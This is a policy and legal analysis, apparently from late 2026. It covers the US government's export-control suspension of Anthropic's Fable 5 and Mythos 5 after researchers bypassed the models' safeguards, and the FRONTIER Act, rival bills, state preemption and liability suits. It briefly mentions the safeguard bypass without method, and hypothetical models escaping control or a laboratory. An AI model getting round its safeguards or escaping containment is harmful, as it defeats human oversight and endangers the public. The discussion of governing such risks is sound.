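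Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass some of the protections, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times (2026). The requirement also covered foreign citizens inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter also threatened penalties.

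According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks later, Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed under the restriction. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government had approved each of its users, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

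Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

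On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of joint work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

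Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, warn them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide computing power for government tests. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Executive Order 14409 makes early access voluntary, but Anthropic negotiated these terms while its main product was off the market.

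### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had shown that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. In his letter, Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

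Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had revealed a few simple software vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

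Anthropic's test results are the most specific evidence available, though they come from the company with the most to lose. The government's evidence is harder to judge because it has not published its own evaluation of the risks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on that evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI as the office responsible for such assessments. Anthropic did not address the alleged refusal in its statements of 12 and 30 June.

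Both accounts could be partly right, because a demonstration can be harmless in itself and still show a gap in the safeguards around a very capable model. Anthropic answers that a narrow bypass exposes only one behaviour, and that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a general bypass.

The government has more trouble explaining why it restricted only Anthropic. If, as Anthropic claims, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things, a foreign spy could have used that model instead. Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. However, two weeks later the administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models, without issuing a legal order as it had with Anthropic. The request suggests that the administration's concern about hacking was not just a pretext.

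### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods.

Information can count as an export without leaving the country. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents.

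BIS normally controls an item by adding it to a public list. It can also send an is-informed letter, which requires one company to get a licence for certain transactions and takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment. In April 2025 BIS used such a letter to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its filing to investors was the only public record of the letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

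Earlier letters to chip companies concerned particular customers, but the letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign citizen in the world, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds, and both are open to challenge.

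One is a section of the 2018 act that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the section requires. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and argued that is-informed letters do not need one. That may be true of such letters in general, but this section of the act may have its own requirements.

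The other ground is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person regardless of country. The department could reply that a Chinese agent can easily open an account from Canada, but that argument would justify a worldwide control on almost anything sold online.

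### Weights, outputs and remote use

The strength of the legal case depends on whether the government is controlling the model's weights, certain outputs, or all use of the model.

Model weights fit export law best because they are a file that someone can copy and send abroad, much like the design of a jet engine. In January 2025, the Biden administration added some weights to the control list through its AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but not those whose weights the developer had already published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

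But a control on weights would not have taken Fable 5 away from its customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers when people use a model through a website or app. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw.

It is less certain that the regulations cover a model's outputs. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Detailed instructions given to a foreign user for building a controlled cyber weapon could meet that definition, but a translated letter or a recipe would not. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to make or use. To justify blocking all answers because a few might be dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters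 could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was in dispute.

Remote use fits the definition of an export least well, yet the letter depended on treating it as one. A customer in Paris who asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet receives neither the weights nor the source code. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet in this way is not an export. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. An agency can change its interpretation of a law, but a court would probably expect it to explain why, and the letter was a poor place to do so because the public could not read it.

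### What the Remote Access Security Act would change

On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would fill this gap by letting BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. But the bill applies to any item under American export jurisdiction, so it could also cover AI models.

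The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* summarises the definition. Remote access means that a foreign person uses an item through a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. Baker McKenzie (2026) adds that the government would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. If it did so for a model hosted in Virginia, the results might be as follows:

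| Situation | Is it an export under current law? | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the weights to a laboratory in Paris | Yes, if the weights are a controlled item | It would not need to |
| A French engineer on a work visa handles the weights in San Francisco | Yes, as a deemed export, on the same condition | It would not need to |
| A French customer in Paris uses the model online | Doubtful | Yes |
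| A French student in Boston uses the model online | Doubtful | Probably, since the servers are elsewhere |
| An American citizen in Boston uses the model online | No | No |

Even if the bill passed, someone could still argue that a model is not an "item" under the 2018 act, because the Commerce Department had never before treated a whole model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

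Critics of the June letter cite the bill as evidence against the letter, because Congress would hardly need to grant a power that BIS already had. BIS had pushed for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government can answer that legislators sometimes clarify a power that already exists, and that a bill only one chamber has passed is weak evidence of what a 2018 law means. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill in December 2025, but neither version had become law by mid-November 2026. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

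### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not forbid Anthropic to serve American citizens, but the company cut them off because it could not tell which users were citizens. The order covered foreign citizens inside the United States as well as abroad, and an internet address can suggest a user's location but not their citizenship.

Business customers made this harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many companies build models into their own software, which sends requests automatically on behalf of staff. Anthropic might see only the company's account, not whether the person behind a request was American, and a wrong guess could bring criminal penalties.

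With more warning, a developer could ask users for identity documents, or serve only organisations that promise to check their staff. Many people would object to showing a passport to use a chatbot, and the developer could still break the law by mistake. The June exemption for Mythos 5 approved whole organisations along with their foreign employees, so Anthropic did not have to check each person's citizenship. This approach is practical for a limited list of users, but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

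The export rules would probably not apply to a model that only Americans used. They cover exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes are transfers within a foreign country. A deemed export requires a foreign person. A developer could therefore keep selling a model at home if it reliably limited the model to American citizens and permanent residents and kept foreign employees away from it. This limit also makes export controls a poor response to some of the dangers, because they could not stop an American criminal from using the model to attack an American hospital.

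They would also do little about models whose weights anyone can already download. At a G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" would hurt its AI companies as well as their foreign customers, according to the National Law Review. Chinese developers offer downloadable models without that risk, so repeated use of the power could drive customers to Chinese models.

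### What can a company do about such a letter?

A company can apply to BIS for a licence or try to persuade it to withdraw the letter. Either way, the department that issued the order decides. The House members asked what criteria the department would use to grant a licence or restore access, and how long this would take.

Suing is difficult because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. A company would instead have to show that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. It could make a good argument that the department had exceeded its powers by pointing to the doubtful status of remote use. It would find it harder to win a dispute about how dangerous the flaw was, since judges are reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

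Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The American company had employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. Its complaint argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). The department withdrew the order a week later. Courts usually dismiss a case once the challenged order is withdrawn, unless the challenger can show that the government is likely to do the same thing again.

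Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, and this probably got its models back sooner than a lawsuit would have. Other developers are likely to make the same choice, so courts may rarely test the government's theory.

The government's best defence of the letter is that writing a public rule can take months and publishing the details of a flaw could help attackers exploit it. That justifies acting before explaining the standard, but not leaving the standard unexplained after Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary or political decisions.

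### Developments since July

No second letter restricting a frontier model had become public by early December. But according to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS can restrict their models if they bypass the process in Executive Order 14409.

BIS has not turned the June letter into a general rule either. Mayer Brown had suggested that it publish the technical features that would make a model subject to control, so that developers could tell whether theirs was at risk. BIS's main AI rule since then, an interim rule on overseas data centres that took effect on 19 November, requires licences for chips. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for all of that rule, but BIS has a stronger basis for it than for the letter, because the chips have physically left the United States, whereas Fable 5 was running on a server that foreign users could reach only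 through the internet.

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and with it the listed control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. BIS therefore removed the AI control with the firmest legal basis five months after enforcing one with a much weaker basis. The repeal does not prevent another letter like Anthropic's, because the military intelligence regulation can apply to any item under BIS's jurisdiction, including unlisted items.

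## What would the bills in Congress change?

The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier AI, would give the Commerce Department binding powers over the largest developers, including the power to halt a model in an emergency. The version introduced in July 2026 would also stop states from enforcing much of their own frontier AI laws. The bill's Democratic co-author now wants stricter state laws to stay in force, but her Republican co-author has not agreed. Neither chamber had voted on the bill by early December.

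### From a moratorium to a safety bill

Early attempts at preemption would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. In 2025, supporters put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, but the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add preemption to the defence bill for fiscal year 2026 also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast.

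On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have faced federal duties much like those in the state frontier laws, and audits by licensed outside auditors. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office also lists $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, and protection for whistleblowers, who could recover double their lost pay.

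The preemption clause drew most of the criticism. Trahan's office acknowledged that it would displace AB 2013, California's law on training data, and part of a California law on labelling AI-generated content. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, among the critics and two technology trade groups among the supporters. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

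State legislators objected too, and 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft was harmful overall.

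The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees would have had to consider it, so its authors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved its share of the resulting bills in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

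### Duties under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with four co-sponsors, two from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and AI spending:

| Tier | Duties |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
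| Large frontier developer | All of the above; publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an outside auditor every year; summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months; register and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | All of the above; retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which reports at least every six months |

Much of this comes from the state laws, but parts are stricter. Under state law, no official decides how much protection a framework must provide. The FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks. A developer with a very weak framework could then break the law even if it followed its framework fully. The Under Secretary would also receive unredacted copies of documents that developers publish with redactions, while the states only require developers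 to keep those copies.

The bill also counts more events as critical safety incidents. A developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights or the loss of control of a model, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report July's break-in at Hugging Face within 72 hours if at least one of the models involved took more than 10^26 operations to train.

A duty to report an escape does not by itself prevent one. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the break-in by seeking new containment language and a committee vote in September.

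Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that ignored its framework for 30 days could be fined up to $30 million, far more than the states can seek for a single violation. The fines would also apply to smaller frontier developers, which the state penalty clauses don't cover.

State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement. They could opt in to receive incident reports and redacted audit reports, and could then sue developers under the federal act. They would normally have to notify the Justice Department before suing. If the department sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

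The July bill dropped the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that an employee could report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them for it.

### How the licensed verifiers would work

The yearly audit for large developers checks whether a company has followed its framework, while an IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research, for example, against a small chance of a deadly cyberattack, so two careful verifiers could disagree about the same model.

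To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a testing plan. The developer would have to give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to reasonable security measures. The IVO would send each assessment to the Under Secretary at the same time as the developer, so the developer could not negotiate over the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer would have to publish a redacted copy.

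The bill does not explicitly require developers to make the changes an IVO recommends, though the Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That gives it a reason to be strict. But the bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

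The first assessments could come more than 18 months after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing very large developers would have a year after the first suitable IVO was licensed to retain one.

### The power to halt a model

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The department took this kind of action against Anthropic in June 2026 under disputed authority, and Section 8 would provide a clear legal basis for it.

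The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could then request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it based on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to up to ten years in prison.

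This process would be fairer than the one Anthropic got, but it might not have ended the June shutdown any sooner. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it, and the shutdown lasted just 18 days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, although Congress would receive a copy of either within three days.

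Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like the one to Anthropic would be unenforceable if such a risk was a substantial part of the reason for it. But officials could give a different reason, such as the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the model, and a court would have to decide what had motivated them. The limit also would not protect models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which probably include most of the Claude models released in 2026.

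### What the July text would do to state laws

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas at the core of the state frontier laws: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets.

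The savings clauses would preserve four kinds of state law:

- general laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for companies and people who use AI, as long as they do not regulate how developers build or release models
- laws that protect children from harm by AI systems
- rules for the state government's own purchases and use of AI

California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, for instance, could probably continue because it relies on general nuisance and competition law. The state whistleblower protections also seem safe, since they fall outside the three areas. AB 2013 is more likely to survive than it was under the June draft, because section 9(b) covers training disclosures only if they relate to catastrophic risk. In a release from Trahan's office, Nat Purser, who had been worried by the June draft, welcomed the narrower preemption.

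In other ways, the July text restricts the states more. Its preemption has no end date, while the June draft's would have expired after three years. Its clause on incident reports also covers any "AI model", not only frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to require a report about a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the federal act would not require one either.

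The word "new" is also ambiguous. A state could argue that a duty already in force is not new, so the clause does not affect it. Developers would reply that the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such laws, and that the sponsors' summary names three existing laws. The developers' reading is probably stronger, but Congress could easily settle the matter by stating which laws the clause covers.

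### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with what she calls "floor preemption". According to Broadband Breakfast, the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

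Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presented the bill in July as a national framework. A federal floor that states could exceed would weaken that aim, because developers would still have to check each state's law for stricter rules. It would also remove the bill's main drawback for states.

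### An example: the Illinois audit

Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model, had revenue of $1 billion in each of the past three years and spent $2 billion on AI over the same period. Its yearly revenue is high enough for Illinois to require an annual audit from 1 January 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act it is a large developer, but it does not need an IVO because its three-year revenue of $3 billion is below the $5 billion needed for the top tier. Suppose also that the bill becomes law on 1 July 2027.

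| | Illinois law alone | July text | Floor version, if its other terms stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance audit | From 1 January 2028 | Federal audit, with an auditor hired by 1 July 2028; Illinois could not require its own | Federal audit, plus the Illinois one if it counts as more protective |
| What the auditor checks | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements | Framework | Framework, and the other Illinois subjects if that audit survives |
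| Assessment by a licensed IVO | No | No | No |
| Report of stolen weights if nobody is hurt | No | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for breaking the framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | The federal fine, and possibly the Illinois one |

Under the July text, the company would face a single, narrower audit at a later date. The ban on state rules has no delayed start, so it would take effect in July 2027, while the company would have another year to hire its federal auditor. Illinois could not require the company to hire an auditor in January 2028 as planned. California's requirement to publish and follow a framework would also lapse until the federal requirement began. Congress could close this gap by having the ban and the federal requirements take effect on the same day.

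Under a federal floor, whether Illinois could still require its audit would depend on how the two laws are compared. Illinois would argue that its audit is more protective because it covers more subjects. The company could reply that the federal act as a whole protects the public better because it sets minimum standards for frameworks and has higher fines. Illinois would probably win if the laws were compared rule by rule, and the company would have a better chance if they were compared as a whole. Even if both audits applied, the same firm could probably do both, because the two laws have similar requirements for auditors.

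It is not yet clear who would decide, a question Broadband Breakfast also raised about Trahan's summary. If the final text does not name anyone, judges would have to decide, probably after the company sued Illinois or the state tried to fine it. That could take years, and another court might reach a different conclusion about another state's law. Congress could instead let the Under Secretary decide, or at least define the test in the act. Federal medical privacy law offers a model. It leaves "more stringent" state laws in place, and federal regulations define that phrase.

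The floor would not preserve every provision of the state laws. For example, the federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's weaker 15-day deadline.

### Rival bills

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed a much broader bill. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that her draft, which she calls the Trump America AI Act, would override at least some state AI laws but leave states some consumer protection powers. The text, the U.S. Senate's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Companies would have to report every quarter how many jobs they had cut because of AI. The bill would also repeal Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits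 over what their users post. Because it also covers copyright and children's safety, the bill has many potential opponents.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a narrower bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from releasing an advanced AI system unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, relies on private verifiers. One part of Blackburn's bill is similar to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, with sections on an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and an obligation to participate.

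Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, and would override some state laws on the same subjects. Its main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that, in an emergency, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Requiring a judge's approval would give developers more protection against a mistaken or political order, which Anthropic has obvious reasons to want, but the government might lose time in a real emergency.

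Some Democrats want to go much further. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a federal charter to operate, and Congress itself would have to approve charters for those worth at least $1 billion (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Her plan would also require approval for high-risk systems before release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills to pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, so the pause would affect many more models than that act would.

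Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline for another bill on 19 November, the same day as Trahan (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy's involvement could help, since any of these bills will need Republican votes. Beyer also co-chairs a new cross-party House group on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members.

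### The votes after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they will be able to pass an AI bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, opponents can keep debate open with a filibuster, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. Even if all 56 Democrats supported a bill, they would need four Republicans to join them.

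In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for an energy bill on who should pay for the power grid upgrades that data centres need. Senate Democrats, then in the minority, blocked it in a 57 to 43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

The president could also veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 259 representatives and 56 senators, Democrats would need the votes of 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

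President Trump might well object to a federal floor, because it would preserve the kind of state law his administration has tried to stop. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill. But Bullock describes a remarkable shift in what officials have said and done about AI since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and the White House Accord raises the possibility of turning its safety promises into law. Trump might find a ceiling easier to sign, but many Democrats would probably vote against it.

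Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own AI framework instead of Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

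Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. No such vote had been reported by early December, and the reported push to add AI measures to the year-end defence bill was about chip exports. The FRONTIER Act and the Remote Access Security Act will both lapse unless Congress passes them before 3 January 2027. Keith reports that at the Washington panel on 1 December, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one either. Matt Schruers, speaking for the technology industry, expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

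## How do older laws reach AI developers?

AI developers have to obey many laws that do not mention AI. These laws forbid companies from misleading customers, selling dangerously defective products, acting carelessly or endangering the public. By the end of November 2026, ten states had used them to sue OpenAI, and the FTC was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. As of early December, there was no known ruling on OpenAI's liability in the state cases.

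### What a plaintiff must prove

| Law | Who usually sues | What the plaintiff must prove | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on deceptive practices | FTC | The company said something, or left something out, that was likely to mislead reasonable customers about a matter important to them | An order to stop; fines if the company later breaks the order |
| Federal ban on unfair practices | FTC | The practice is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh | The same |
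| State consumer protection law | State attorneys general, sometimes customers | Usually a deceptive or unfair practice, as under federal law; a state often need not prove that anyone was harmed | An order to stop, refunds and a fine for each violation |
| Product liability | Injured people | The product's design was defective or its warnings were inadequate, and this caused the injury | Damages |
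| Negligence | Injured people | The company owed the plaintiff a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm | Damages |
| Public nuisance | States and cities | The company substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares, such as safety | An order to remove the danger or pay for its removal |

The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's quickest way to get refunds for consumers. The agency usually negotiates an order that the company must obey for years, and violating that order can lead to large fines. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

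A plaintiff in a product liability case may first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, because courts have traditionally not treated words and ideas as products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That reasoning applies more easily to an app on sale than to an experimental model that escapes from a laboratory.

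A company hacked by an escaped model would more naturally sue for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to a stranger and that reasonable precautions would have prevented the attack. Courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which may be the only losses a cyberattack causes. Plaintiffs often combine several theories in case one fails. For example, the private suit in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition.

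Public nuisance law originally dealt with problems such as blocked roads and foul smells. States have since used it against whole industries, with mixed results. California courts ordered three companies to pay for removing lead paint from homes because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

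### The FTC investigation

In mid-October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the demands are part of a consumer protection investigation that began in the summer. Each demand is more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

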